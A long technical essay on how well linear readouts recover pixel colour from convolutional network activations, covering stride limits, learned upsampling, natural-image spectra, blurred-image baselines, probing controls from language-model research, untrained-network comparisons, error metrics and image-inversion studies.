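A linear readout cannot recover stripes one pixel wide that alternate between black (0) and white (1). The first filters of ResNet-50 move two pixels at a time, one black column and one white, so each filter covers the same pattern at every step and gives the same output. Every later layer is also constant away from the border, where padding interferes. All the interior hypercolumns are therefore identical, and interpolating between them changes nothing. Whatever its weights, the readout predicts one colour for the whole interior. The best prediction is a mid-grey of 0.5, which gives an R² of 0.

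Doubling the width of the stripes only partly solves the problem. The grid positions now fall alternately on black and white columns, and interpolation gives every column in between a value of 0.5. Where the true columns are 0, 0, 1, 1, the best prediction is 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5. Its squared errors sum to 0.5, compared with 1 for predicting the mean, so R² is 0.5.

VGG-16 has no such limit, because its first map has a stride of 1 and therefore a separate vector for each of the 50,176 pixels. One-pixel stripes produce activations that alternate from column to column, and a shared readout can turn these back into black and white. But the first map alone could supply nearly all of the colour, so we could learn little about VGG-16's late layers from an all-layer score.

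### Predicting a block of pixels at once

ResNet-50 may still encode the stripes even though the readout produces a grey image. Shifting the stripes by one column swaps black and white under each filter, which generally changes the activations, so the feature map can distinguish "black on the left" from "white on the left". The readout does not recover this difference only because it applies the same three weighted sums to every pixel.

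A block readout removes that restriction. It predicts all the pixels in a square from the vector at the corresponding grid position, using separate weights for each pixel. For the first map of ResNet-50, that means 12 weighted sums, one for each colour channel of each pixel in a 2×2 block. The left and right columns have their own weights, so the readout can recover the stripes. It is still linear and is equivalent to a transposed convolution, in which each grid position spreads a small learned pattern over the output.

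The number of channels then becomes the limit:

| Feature map | Block (pixels) | Colour values in the block | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 2×2 | 12 | 64 |
| First stage | 4×4 | 48 | 256 |
| Second stage | 8×8 | 192 | 512 |
| Third stage | 16×16 | 768 | 1,024 |
| Fourth stage | 32×32 | 3,072 | 2,048 |

Only the last map has fewer channels than colour values, so a block there can have at most 2,048 free values out of 3,072.

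Over all five maps, a block readout has about 7.2 million weights, 6.3 million of them for the last stage, whereas the shared readout has 11,712. The block readout also tests whether a vector describes the layout of colours across its square, whereas the shared readout tests whether an activation describes the colour at its own location. Razavian and colleagues' experiment is the extreme case of a block readout, in which one vector predicts every pixel of the image.

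The wider filters that Hariharan and colleagues tried are an intermediate option. For colour, they would help to separate a pixel from its neighbours, since overlapping patches add equations. The output would still have one number per grid position and colour, so it would be no sharper. On the one-pixel stripes, the prediction would stay grey because the neighbouring activations are all identical too.

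### Learned upsampling takes its detail from the image

Researchers who need features at every pixel for other tasks have developed methods that produce much sharper feature maps than bilinear interpolation. Most of these methods would invalidate a test of how well pixel colours can be predicted from the network's activations.

Fu, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *FeatUp*, offer two versions. The first replaces each bilinear average with a guided one:

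F_high(i) = (1/Z) Σ_k F_low(k) · s(i, k) · d(i, k)

where F_low is the coarse feature map, d is larger for nearby positions, s is larger where the full-size image looks similar at i and k, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose a pixel lies halfway between one grid position on a red car, where the readout gives a red value of 0.9, and another on the road, where it gives 0.3. Bilinear interpolation predicts 0.6. If the pixel looks like the car and the guidance puts 95% of the weight there, the prediction is 0.87. A pixel just across the boundary gets 0.33. The edge is now crisp, but its location came from the image and not from the backbone's activations.

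In the second version, Fu and colleagues fit a small network to a single image, with the pixel's coordinates and colours as inputs and a detailed feature vector as output. A readout on such features could recover the colour because the colour was an input. This is a less obvious form of the mistake of including the image in the hypercolumn. The guided average is a milder case because it only mixes existing vectors. On one-pixel stripes, where these vectors are all the same, it would still give a uniform grey.

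In one example, *Upsample Anything* (2025) rebuilds a high-resolution photograph from a 7×7-pixel version of it, using the full-size original as guidance. The small version has only 49 values per colour channel, so nearly all of the detail must come from the original.

None of this is a flaw when labelling objects, where the image is a legitimate input. *AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025) is a trained upsampler that works on the features of any backbone without retraining. *AnchorUp* (Horikawa, Toida and colleagues, 2026) starts from bilinear interpolation and learns only a correction, which is concentrated at edges and fine structures and is nearly flat elsewhere. Horikawa, Toida and colleagues state that the extra detail "has to come from the image".

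The gains over plain interpolation have been uneven. Horikawa and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the enlarged features of seven backbones. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the average overlap score was 56.8 for bilinear interpolation, 56.1 for *FeatUp*, 56.8 for *AnyUp* and 60.8 for *AnchorUp*. Fu and colleagues had earlier found that *FeatUp* improved on bilinear interpolation, scoring 43.4 for the guided version and 47.4 for the single-image version, against 42.4. They used different images and fitted their classifiers on the coarse features before applying them to the enlarged ones, which may explain some of the difference. Bilinear interpolation is a reasonable choice for a pixel readout, with the advantage that it adds nothing from the image to the features.

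The backbone itself is a fairer source of detail. Fu and colleagues train their upsamplers on features from slightly shifted, zoomed and flipped copies of the image, because each copy places the grid differently over the scene. One could use the shifts alone, without the guidance. Four runs of ResNet-50, with the image moved by zero or one pixel horizontally and vertically, give a first-layer vector centred on every pixel, which is enough to recover the one-pixel stripes. Doing the same for the last stage would take 1,024 runs. The score would then measure what the network computes over many shifted inputs rather than what one pass preserves.

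### How much of a photograph is coarse

One-pixel stripes are the worst case, and photographs contain little detail of that kind. One can measure this by splitting an image into waves of different spatial frequency, counted in cycles per image. A wave with 3 cycles goes from light to dark and back three times across the picture. The power spectrum gives the average squared strength of the waves at each frequency f, and in natural images it falls roughly as 1/f².

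If the power of each wave in an image falls as 1/f², every octave, or doubling of frequency, contributes the same amount of variance. Waves in a two-dimensional image have directions as well as frequencies, so the number of distinct waves between f and 2f grows as f², which cancels the fall in power. An image 224 pixels wide has frequencies from 1 to 112 cycles, because the shortest possible wave takes up two pixels. That range spans 6.8 octaves, so each octave holds about 15% of the variance.

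A grid of n cells across can represent waves of up to n/2 cycles, since each cycle needs at least two cells. Its share of the variance within an image is therefore

share = ln(n/2) / ln(112)

For the 7×7 grid of the last stage, the share of variance is ln(3.5)/ln(112), or 27%. Each doubling of the grid's width adds one octave, which raises the share to 41% for 14 cells per side, 56% for 28, 71% for 56 and 85% for 112. The finest map of ResNet-50 can therefore reach 85% of the variance with a quarter as many free values as there are pixels.

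Measured spectra vary around 1/f². Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, found that the statistics of woodland photographs look the same at different scales. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reports that power fell as about 1/f^1.81 in its data. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports an exponent close to 2 for 128×128 patches from another well-known collection.

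Other measurements are steeper. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives a typical value of about 2.4 for natural scenes. For ImageNet, the most relevant collection here, *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports 2.46. Randono's STL10 images gave about 3. The exponent also depends on the type of scene. In *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments*, Tabandeh and Spitschan (2026) measured 671 scenes as they would stimulate melanopsin, a light-sensitive pigment in the eye. Doubling their most common amplitude slopes to convert them to power gives exponents of about 2.8 indoors and 2.2 outdoors.

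For an exponent α other than 2, the share becomes

share = (1 − (n/2)^(2−α)) / (1 − 112^(2−α))

and the exponent makes a large difference for the coarse grids:

| Grid | α = 1.81 | α = 2 | α = 2.46 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 19% | 27% | 49% | 72% |
| 14×14 | 31% | 41% | 67% | 86% |
| 28×28 | 45% | 56% | 79% | 94% |
| 56×56 | 61% | 71% | 89% | 97% |
| 112×112 | 79% | 85% | 95% | 99% |

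These calculations rest on several assumptions. The power law has to hold at all frequencies and equally in all directions. The ImageNet exponent comes from a fit that stops at a quarter of the maximum frequency, so most of the step from 56 to 112 cells is extrapolation. Red, green and blue all need the same spectrum, although several of these measurements used greyscale images. The formula also assumes that a grid perfectly reproduces every wave up to its frequency limit, which bilinear interpolation does not. The two-pixel stripes have 56 cycles per image, the limit of the 112×112 grid, and interpolation recovered only half of their variance. Finally, the activations must contain the values the readout needs. Real readouts should therefore fall below the figures calculated for their images.

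However, the table understates the overall R² in one respect, because it covers only variation within an image. Images also differ in their average colour, which even a single value per colour can capture. If these differences made up 30% of the variance in the test set, the 27% for a 7×7 grid would become an overall R² of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.49, and the 85% for the finest grid would become 0.90.

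### The blurred image as a baseline

A very blurred prediction can therefore still have a high R². With the exponent measured on ImageNet, a 28×28 grid could account for 79% of the variance within images, even though each of its cells covers 64 pixels. Predicting broad areas of light and colour correctly reduces squared error much more than predicting the edges and textures that make objects recognisable. The spectrum contains little information about these edges and textures. Randono describes "cloud noise", random patterns that follow the same power law as photographs without depicting anything, and the shares in the table would be the same for such noise.

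A blurred copy of each test image, scored alongside the readout, can serve as a baseline. To make the copy, one averages the true colours within each cell of a 7×7 grid and enlarges the result by bilinear interpolation, then computes R² against the original. The same procedure applies to 14×14, 28×28, 56×56 and 112×112 grids. It uses the test images themselves, so it requires no assumption about their spectrum, and it includes the losses from interpolation. Cell averages are not quite the best grid values, so a readout could in principle beat the baseline slightly. Fitting the values by least squares would give the true ceiling for each grid. The ceilings depend only on the grids, so they are the same for an untrained ResNet-50.

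The same score can mean different things depending on the baseline. Suppose the blurred copies score 0.49 at 7×7, the resolution of the last stage, and 0.95 at 112×112, the resolution of the first convolution. A score of 0.45 would then be most of what a readout from the last stage alone could reach, but only about half of what a readout from the first convolution could reach.

Scoring a readout only on the variance that a blurred image leaves unexplained helps show how much fine detail it recovers. For example, a 56×56 blur might explain 89% of the variance and an all-layer readout 93%. If the readout gets the coarse part exactly right, it explains 4 of the 11 percentage points that the blur misses, so it recovers only about 36% of the detail finer than the 56×56 grid.

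## Information, linear accessibility and what the score measures

A blurred copy of an image shows how much of a readout's score can be achieved without fine detail. Interpreting the score as evidence about the activations also requires care, because a readout can fail to predict a colour that the activations completely determine, or succeed even though training did nothing to preserve that colour.

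### Three ways to measure what activations contain

Mutual information counts everything that the activations F reveal about a pixel's colour Y:

I(F; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | F)

Here H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to specify the colour, and H(Y | F) is the number still needed by someone who knows the activations. H(Y | F) does not depend on how hard it is to work out the colour from the activations. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

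To get a more practical measure, Xu and colleagues limit the observer to a chosen set of predictors, V. Each predictor takes in the activations and assigns a probability to every possible colour. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true colour. Usable information is the reduction in error that the activations make possible:

I_V(F → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | F)

where H_V(Y | F) is the lowest average error of any predictor in V, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without access to the activations. If V contains every function, the result is mutual information again. Suppose instead that V contains only bell curves with a variance of ½, centred on a weighted sum of the activations. The negative logarithm is then the squared error plus a constant, so

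I_V(F → Y) = Var(Y) − MSE = R² · Var(Y)

where MSE is the mean squared error of the best linear readout and Var(Y) is the summed variance of red, green and blue. Linear R² is therefore a measure of information too, but for an observer who can only take weighted sums and who cares about squared error.

The three measures can differ widely. Take a signed colour value u, such as red minus green, that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Suppose a feature outputs u³. The averages of u², u⁴ and u⁶ are 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7, so the best linear readout has

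R² = (1/5)² / (1/3 · 1/7) = 0.84

The cube root would recover u exactly, but a linear readout can only multiply u³ by a constant. The best constant is 1.4, which gives 1.4 when u is 1 and 0.175 when u is 0.5. If the feature outputs |u| instead, positive and negative values of u cancel in the average of u·|u|, so the best weight and R² are both 0.

The table adds the ReLU and gives information in bits, assuming that u takes one of 256 equally spaced values and so needs 8 bits to specify.

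| Feature | Information about u (bits) | Best R², any function | Best R², linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| u³ | 8 | 1 | 0.84 |
| max(u, 0) | 4.5 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| \|u\| | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The feature |u| loses only the sign and still has the lowest score. A non-linear readout would not help, because if |u| is 0.6, then u is equally likely to be 0.6 or −0.6, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 0. The ReLU loses much more information but scores 0.80.

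A feature that scores zero on its own can still be useful when combined with another. For example, |u| has a score of zero, but using it alongside the ReLU's output raises the linear R² from 0.80 to 1, because 2·max(u, 0) − |u| equals u for every value of u.

### Raw pixels already give a perfect score

Most readout studies look for information that is not in a convenient form in the input. Alain and Bengio's classifiers, for example, were almost useless on raw pixels but did much better on late activations. Similarly, Razavian and colleagues found that ridge regression located facial landmarks, such as points around the eyes and mouth, much more accurately from AlexNet's activations than from raw RGB values.

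The raw pixels predict a pixel's colour with an R² of 1, so no layer can do better. A linear readout of pixel colour can therefore measure only the colour information that the network has lost or encoded non-linearly.

The score can still rise from one layer to the next. If one layer outputs u³ and the next approximates the cube root, the linear R² for predicting u rises from 0.84 towards 1. Mutual information cannot increase from one layer to the next, but computation can create usable information. In this example, the later layer would only restore a colour that was fully accessible in the input.

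### From a high score to a claim about learning

The claim that a high score shows a network has learned to encode colour rests on three premises:

1. The readout predicts colour accurately in new images.
2. A weighted sum is too simple to work out the colour by itself, so the activations must already contain it in an accessible form.
3. Activations contain a quantity in an accessible form only if training put it there.

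The first premise needs a baseline, because "accurately" has no meaning without one. The second is reasonable for a linear readout, although the activations may encode an estimate based on the pixel's surroundings rather than the pixel's own colour. The third is the weakest, because the colour is already in the input image and a network can preserve it without having learned to do so.

Haroon, Lakshman and colleagues (2026) make the same kind of inference in *Diagnosing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry*. They studied a network that estimates depth from a photograph of an object lit with a striped pattern. They state that if a readout predicts a target accurately, the activations must encode that target explicitly or make it easy to compute. They concluded that the network encodes edges more explicitly than depth because the mean squared error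 was 0.000379 for edges and 0.001069 for depth. However, they used four-layer convolutional networks as readouts, which can do a good deal of computing themselves, and did not compare the results with those of an untrained network.

Raw errors for two different targets do not support that comparison. If the edge maps varied about a third as much as the depth maps, the two R² values would be nearly equal. The conclusion may well be right, since Haroon and colleagues had evidence from other tests that their network relied on object boundaries. The readout errors add little evidence for it.

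### What untrained networks preserve

Random filters can preserve images very well. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, gave VGG-19 random weights and reconstructed photographs by searching for images whose activations matched those of the originals. The untrained network gave better reconstructions than the trained one. From the trained network's last pooling layer, they could rarely recover even the outlines of objects.

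For their main untrained network, Kun He and colleagues drew several random sets of weights for each layer and kept the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey. Purely random weights also gave smaller reconstruction errors than trained ones on the image they used for that comparison, so this selection doesn't explain the whole result. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) cites a proof that networks with random Gaussian filters preserve the distances between their inputs. This is a possible theoretical reason for the result, because images that differ clearly would then have clearly different activations.

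Reconstruction by search shows that the information is present, but not that it is linearly accessible. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used images of single objects with varying shapes, textures and colours, and fitted linear classifiers to name one of seven colours from a network's late activations. The classifiers reached perfect accuracy on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet and on an untrained ResNet-50. Naming an object's colour is easier than predicting exact RGB values at every pixel. But if random weights can make colour this accessible, a high score is poor evidence that a network learned to encode it.

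Readouts in other fields have also scored about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a linear readout of a molecule's drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, although only the trained network could generate useful molecules. *FactoryBench* (2026) reports that an untrained network scored 0.84 in detecting machine faults, about the same as the trained one, and that simple statistics of the raw signal scored 0.83.

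A natural response is to compare the scores of the trained and untrained networks. If the trained network scores higher, training has made colour more accessible. If it scores lower, training has removed colour information or encoded it less linearly. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) recommends comparing a trained network with both an untrained one and the raw input before treating a readout as evidence of learning. Pixel colour can be read perfectly from the raw input by construction, so the untrained network is the informative comparison.

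There is good evidence that the difference can be negative. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify one property, the other properties generally became harder to decode than before training, though decoding accuracy stayed above chance. Training on shape could therefore make colour less accessible even though it does not require the network to ignore colour.

Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, compared trained and random versions of VGG-16 on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. They sampled 250 units per layer and measured the mutual information between each unit's activation and the average brightness of its receptive field. Training greatly reduced this information in the first layer. The positive and negative weights of a trained filter tend to cancel over uniform brightness, whereas the weights of a small random filter often have the same sign. Information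 about contrast in the trained network peaked in the third convolutional layer, where it was higher than in the random network, but fell below the random network's level in later layers.

Muratore and colleagues measured units one at a time, so their results do not translate directly into R². A readout can combine 64 units that each carry a little information about brightness, so the loss of brightness information might be much smaller than in single units. Their results are still a reason to expect training to affect brightness and colour differently.

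A fair comparison requires a new readout for the untrained network, with its own penalty λ, and several sets of random weights. ResNet-50 also rescales each channel by amounts set during training, so the random network needs its own amounts, estimated from a sample of images. A further control would use random filters whose weights have the same sums as those of the trained filters. If these lost as much brightness as the trained filters, the cancelling weights would be enough to explain the loss.

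### Control tasks and the dispute over probes

Much of the debate about readouts comes from research on language models, where readouts are called probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might learn a task itself instead of revealing what the activations contain. They gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

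On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points but made the probe far better at memorising. This supports using a linear readout for colour too.

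Control tasks need some adapting for colour, because colours do not repeat as words do. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a simple version for continuous targets. It shuffles the target values, fits the probe again, and reports

1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the shuffled task)

With squared error, this comes close to R². The best prediction for a shuffled colour is the mean, so the error on the shuffled task is roughly the variance, or higher if the readout overfits. Shuffling adds little to an R² measured on new images. It can still help catch mistakes, since a good score on shuffled colours could mean that the same pixels appear in both the training and test sets.

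A more informative control takes account of position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in text, where a state's position in a chain of reasoning helps to predict the label. It uses two controls, both of which carry over to images:

- Give each pixel position one random colour, the same in every image. The readout can succeed only by recovering the position from the activations, for example through the effects of padding.
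- Shuffle the true colours among images, but only between pixels at the same position. This preserves general patterns, such as blue at the top, and breaks the link to the individual photograph.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to penalising a probe for memorising. They argued that if the purpose is to estimate mutual information, the most accurate probe is always the best one, however complex it is. But they also showed that if every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the model.

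The argument also applies to photographs. If no two photographs in a collection produce identical activations at some layer, a lookup table can recover every pixel from that layer. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should instead find a rigorous way to measure how easily information can be extracted.

Another weakness of control tasks is the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) identified this assumption as the reason its own probe had the lowest selectivity score, even though its other evidence pointed the opposite way. For pixels, the assumption would fail if the activations encoded position clearly enough to help a probe predict a random colour assigned to each position.

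Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the mathematics of the objection but replied that mutual information is the wrong goal. They proposed measuring how much usable information, as defined by Xu and colleagues, the activations add to a baseline. One probe receives only the baseline, another receives the baseline and the activations, and the result is the difference between their scores. They found that information about parts of speech lasted into deeper layers of the language model RoBERTa than earlier comparisons had suggested, and that only the part already available from the input layer had faded.

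For colour, a blurred copy of the image is a better baseline than the raw image, which leaves nothing to explain. Suppose a readout scores 0.89 from the blurred colours alone and 0.94 from the blurred colours and the activations together. The activations then account for 0.05 of the remaining 0.11, or 45% of the detail missing from the blurred copy. Because both readouts receive the coarse colours, this comparison does not assume that the activations supply them perfectly, as comparing separate scores for the blurred colours and the activations would.

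Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used the length of a message to measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a small batch of labels, both fit the same probe to it, and the sender uses that probe to compress the next batch. They repeat this, fitting the probe to more data each time. If the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, the total message is short.

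This separated trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy did. On parts of speech, the first layer above the word embeddings gave an accuracy of 97.8% in the trained ELMo and 95.7% with random weights. The messages were 192 and 294 kilobits long. Voita and Titov worked with a fixed list of labels, but one can adapt the method to colour by treating the readout's errors as a bell curve. Compared with predicting the mean, a readout then saves about

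½ log₂(1 / (1 − R²))

bits per colour value. Suppose a trained and an untrained network both reach an R² of 0.96 after 1,000 images, but after 50 images one is at 0.9 and the other at 0.5. At that point the savings are 1.66 and 0.5 bits, so the message for the first network is shorter even though the final scores are equal.

Researchers have not agreed on a single measure. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes decodability as a matter of degree, since extracting the same information may take more data or a more complex decoder. For a pixel readout, reporting R² at several training-set sizes, for both trained and untrained networks, would provide most of what these methods offer.

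A signal that is easy to extract may still respond to things other than colour. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) generated artificial activations in which a target and an irrelevant property lay along partly overlapping directions. As the overlap grew, the irrelevant property's measured effect on standard probes rose by 0.83 to 0.87, while their decoding performance changed by at most 0.03. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, recommends changing the target property in the input and checking whether the output of the same probe, without refitting, changes to match. For a pixel readout, this would mean recolouring the test photographs.

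### Baselines for a reported score

The simplest baseline always predicts the mean colour of the training images, which gives an R² of about 0. A study that reports absolute error needs this baseline. Razavian and colleagues reported an error of 0.12 without it, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and both the values and the errors are normally distributed, an error of 0.12 corresponds to an R² of 0.43, 0.64 or 0.75 when the standard deviation of the colours is 0.2, 0.25 or 0.3, respectively.

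A readout from each layer alone shows where the accuracy comes from. *Accelerated MRI with Un-trained Neural Networks* (2020) does something similar with a network that builds an image from coarse to fine. For each layer, the paper finds the weighted sum of channels that best matches the image shrunk to that layer's size, and the results gain detail from layer to layer. In a classifier, they would probably lose detail instead. Leaving out one layer at a time is also useful, because a layer that scores nothing alone can still help in combination, as |u| does with the ReLU.

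Suppose a readout from all five feature maps of a trained ResNet-50 scores 0.93, far above the 0 from predicting the mean colour. A 56×56 blur might score 0.89, the first convolution alone 0.92, and an untrained ResNet-50 0.95. In that case, the later layers have added only 0.01, and training has made the colours slightly harder to recover.

### Brightness, colour and the choice of metric

A readout can also get a high RGB score without predicting any colour. Red, green and blue usually rise and fall together in photographs, so most of their variance is variation in brightness. If all three have the same variance and any two have correlation ρ, brightness accounts for a share of

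(1 + 2ρ) / 3

With ρ = 0.9, brightness accounts for 93% of the total variance. A readout that predicts the brightness of every pixel perfectly but outputs a greyscale image would therefore have an R² of 0.93. A readout that explains 92% of the variance in brightness and 80% of the variance in the remaining colour would have a lower overall R², 0.91, even though it recovers most of the colour that the greyscale image lacks.

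Luminance and chroma therefore need separate scores. A simple choice is (R + G + B)/3 for luminance, and R − G and B − (R + G)/2 for chroma. This does not require another fit, because the ridge solution is linear in its targets. Converting the RGB predictions gives the same result as fitting the converted targets directly with the same λ. Separate scores matter especially when comparing trained and untrained networks, because training could reduce access to luminance and improve access to chroma at the same time.

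The choice of error measure can also change which readout looks better. Suppose one readout is off by 0.1 at each of ten pixels, while another is exact at nine and off by 0.5 at the tenth. The second has the lower mean absolute error (0.05 against 0.1), but the first has the lower mean squared error (0.01 against 0.025) and therefore the higher R² (0.8 against 0.5, if the variance of the colours is 0.05). Haroon and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they trained their network to minimise absolute error, which gave a mean absolute error of 2.03 mm and a root mean squared error of 8.24 mm. Training on squared error gave 2.30 mm and 6.80 mm. For a pixel readout, the choice of measure matters most at edges, where a blurred prediction makes a few large errors.

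Image researchers often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. For colours between 0 and 1, it is

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE)

For a given error, PSNR does not depend on how much the image varies, but R² does. A mean squared error of 0.01 gives 20 decibels on any photograph. For a foggy landscape with a variance of 0.01, R² is then 0, and predicting the mean would have done just as well. For a street scene with a variance of 0.1, R² is 0.9.

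On a single test set, PSNR and R² rank readouts in the same order if both use the error over all pixels. The order can change if a study instead calculates PSNR for each image and averages the results. Suppose one readout has an error of 0.01 on each of two images, and another has errors of 0.001 and 0.025. The average PSNR is 20 decibels for the first and 23 for the second, although the second has the larger total error and so the lower R².

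Correlation is less strict than any of these because it ignores errors in overall brightness and contrast. If the true red values are 50, 100 and 150 and the predictions are 100, 125 and 150, the correlation is 1 but R² is only 0.375. Onoo and colleagues used correlation as their main measure of recovered images, then repeated the evaluation with PSNR and several perceptual measures and found the same overall trends. For a pixel readout, reporting the mean squared error and the variance, separately for luminance and chroma, would let readers calculate R² and compare results across sets of images.

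## How much colour and detail survive at each depth

Most of the evidence on what each layer preserves comes from experiments that reconstruct a whole image from the activations. Razavian and colleagues used a linear map. Other researchers trained non-linear decoders or searched for an image with matching activations, and recent work on transformers has combined shallow and deep layers. These methods minimise different errors, and the choice of error can affect how much colour and detail appear to survive as much as the choice of layer does.

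### The expected pre-image

An activation vector is invariant to a change in the image if the change leaves the vector the same. Several images then share one vector, and these images are its pre-images. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox define the expected pre-image as the average of all natural images that could have produced a vector φ, weighted by their probability:

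f(φ) = E[x | φ]

No other prediction has a smaller expected squared error. If a decoder predicts the value c for a pixel x, then

E[(x − c)² | φ] = Var(x | φ) + (E[x | φ] − c)²

The last term is zero when c is the average. What remains is the pixel's variance across the pre-images, which no decoder can remove.

Suppose the activations show that a black region meets a white one to its right somewhere in a row of four pixels, but the edge is equally likely to be in any of five positions: before the first pixel, after the last, or at one of the three boundaries between them. From left to right, the pixels are then white with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With black as 0 and white as 1, these are also the pixel values in the expected pre-image, which therefore shows a gradual ramp even though every possible pre-image has a sharp edge. The less certain the edge's position, the wider the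 blur. Colours are averaged in the same way, so a car that is equally likely to be red (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) or blue (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) appears as a dull purple (0.45, 0.1, 0.45).

Blur has this meaning only if the decoder minimises squared error. A decoder trained to produce realistic pictures would choose one position for the edge and one colour for the car. A decoder that picks a pre-image at random has twice the expected squared error of one that predicts the average. For example, if a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, choosing between them at random gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.25.

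A real decoder may also blur the image because it is too small or was trained on too few examples. Its error is therefore an upper limit on the error caused by information missing from the activations. A decoder can also get a pixel's colour right by inferring it from the objects in the picture, rather than from information about the pixel itself.

### A linear readout from one vector for the whole image

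The colour regression by Razavian and colleagues is the published experiment closest to a pixel readout. It predicted 46×46 images from 4,096 activations in the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, a convolutional network, with a mean absolute error of 0.12. Each unit in that layer takes input from every position in the last feature map, so the activations no longer form a grid.

The target image was only 46×46 pixels, which made the task easier. AlexNet's input is 227 pixels wide, so each target pixel covers a square about five input pixels across. Based on the spectrum measured on ImageNet, a 46×46 grid can hold about 86% of the variance within an image. The regression did not have to predict the remaining 14%, which is the finest detail.

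In another test, they predicted the positions of facial landmarks from the same activations and estimated that the strides and pooling in AlexNet's first two layers reduced accuracy by about 10 pixels in either direction. That is about two pixels in the 46×46 image, which suggests the target was already about as detailed as the layer could support.

This experiment, unlike a multi-layer readout, used one vector for the whole image and separate weights for each pixel. The result shows that one late vector linearly encodes the rough layout of colours across the image, even though the network has merged all positions. It does not show whether an activation encodes the colour at its own location. It is also a poor guide to the score of a multi-layer readout, which includes early layers with much finer grids.

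### Decoding AlexNet layer by layer

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of a near-copy of AlexNet. The network has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8), and fc8 gives the category scores. Each decoder passes the activations through several layers and enlarges the result step by step into an image. The decoders are trained to minimise squared pixel error, so each one's output approximates the probability-weighted average of the images that could have produced the activations.

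The reconstructions from the convolutional layers look very similar to the photographs, with less fine detail at each successive layer. Quality drops clearly between conv5 and fc6. The images from fc7 and fc8 are blurred, but they still show the right colours and the approximate positions of large objects.

Dosovitskiy and Brox measured error as the distance between each reconstruction and its original, divided by the average distance between two test images. Two unrelated images are about √2 times as far from each other as each is from the mean image, so always predicting the mean would score about 0.71. Reconstructions from fc6 had roughly twice the error of those from conv5. Because R² depends on squared error, the unexplained variance must have risen about fourfold, for example from 5% to 20%.

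Quality probably drops between conv5 and fc6 because conv5 still has a 6×6 grid and fc6 has none. The number of activations does not explain the drop. The output shrinks by a factor of seven from conv4 to conv5, from 64,896 numbers to 9,216, without a comparable loss of quality. From conv5 to fc6 it shrinks only from 9,216 to 4,096.

To see how well a network of this shape could preserve images, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained autoencoders, adjusting AlexNet's weights along with the decoder's. This made the reconstruction errors from the higher layers much lower. The autoencoder could reconstruct images almost perfectly from conv5, and even its images from the fully connected layers were far less blurred. The 9,216 numbers in conv5 are therefore enough for a very good copy, but AlexNet's original weights do not use them that way.

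Dosovitskiy and Brox use the gap between the two errors to estimate how much information is lost by training for classification. This may be an overestimate, because an autoencoder can also rearrange information already present into a form its decoder handles more easily.

The autoencoders did best from conv4 and had a fairly high error from conv1. Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute this to conv1's stride of 4 and the pooling after it, which discard fine detail. When they removed the stride, the autoencoders' error fell considerably. A deeper decoder can partly make up for the lost detail by learning what images usually look like. A linear readout has little capacity to learn this, so the autoencoder results are not a reason to expect a linear readout to do better from conv4 than from conv1.

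Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every non-zero activation in a layer with the same positive value before decoding. This had unexpectedly little effect on reconstructions from fc6 and fc7, whereas deleting a random half of the activations did more damage. Nearly all the recoverable information in fc6 lies in which units are active.

This could put a linear readout at a disadvantage. Suppose an activation takes the values 0, 1 and 9 equally often, and the pixel is black for 0 and white for the other two. Whether the unit is active determines the pixel's colour, but the best linear prediction from the activation's value has an R² of only 0.34. Adding an on/off copy of each activation to the readout's inputs would show whether this happens in practice.

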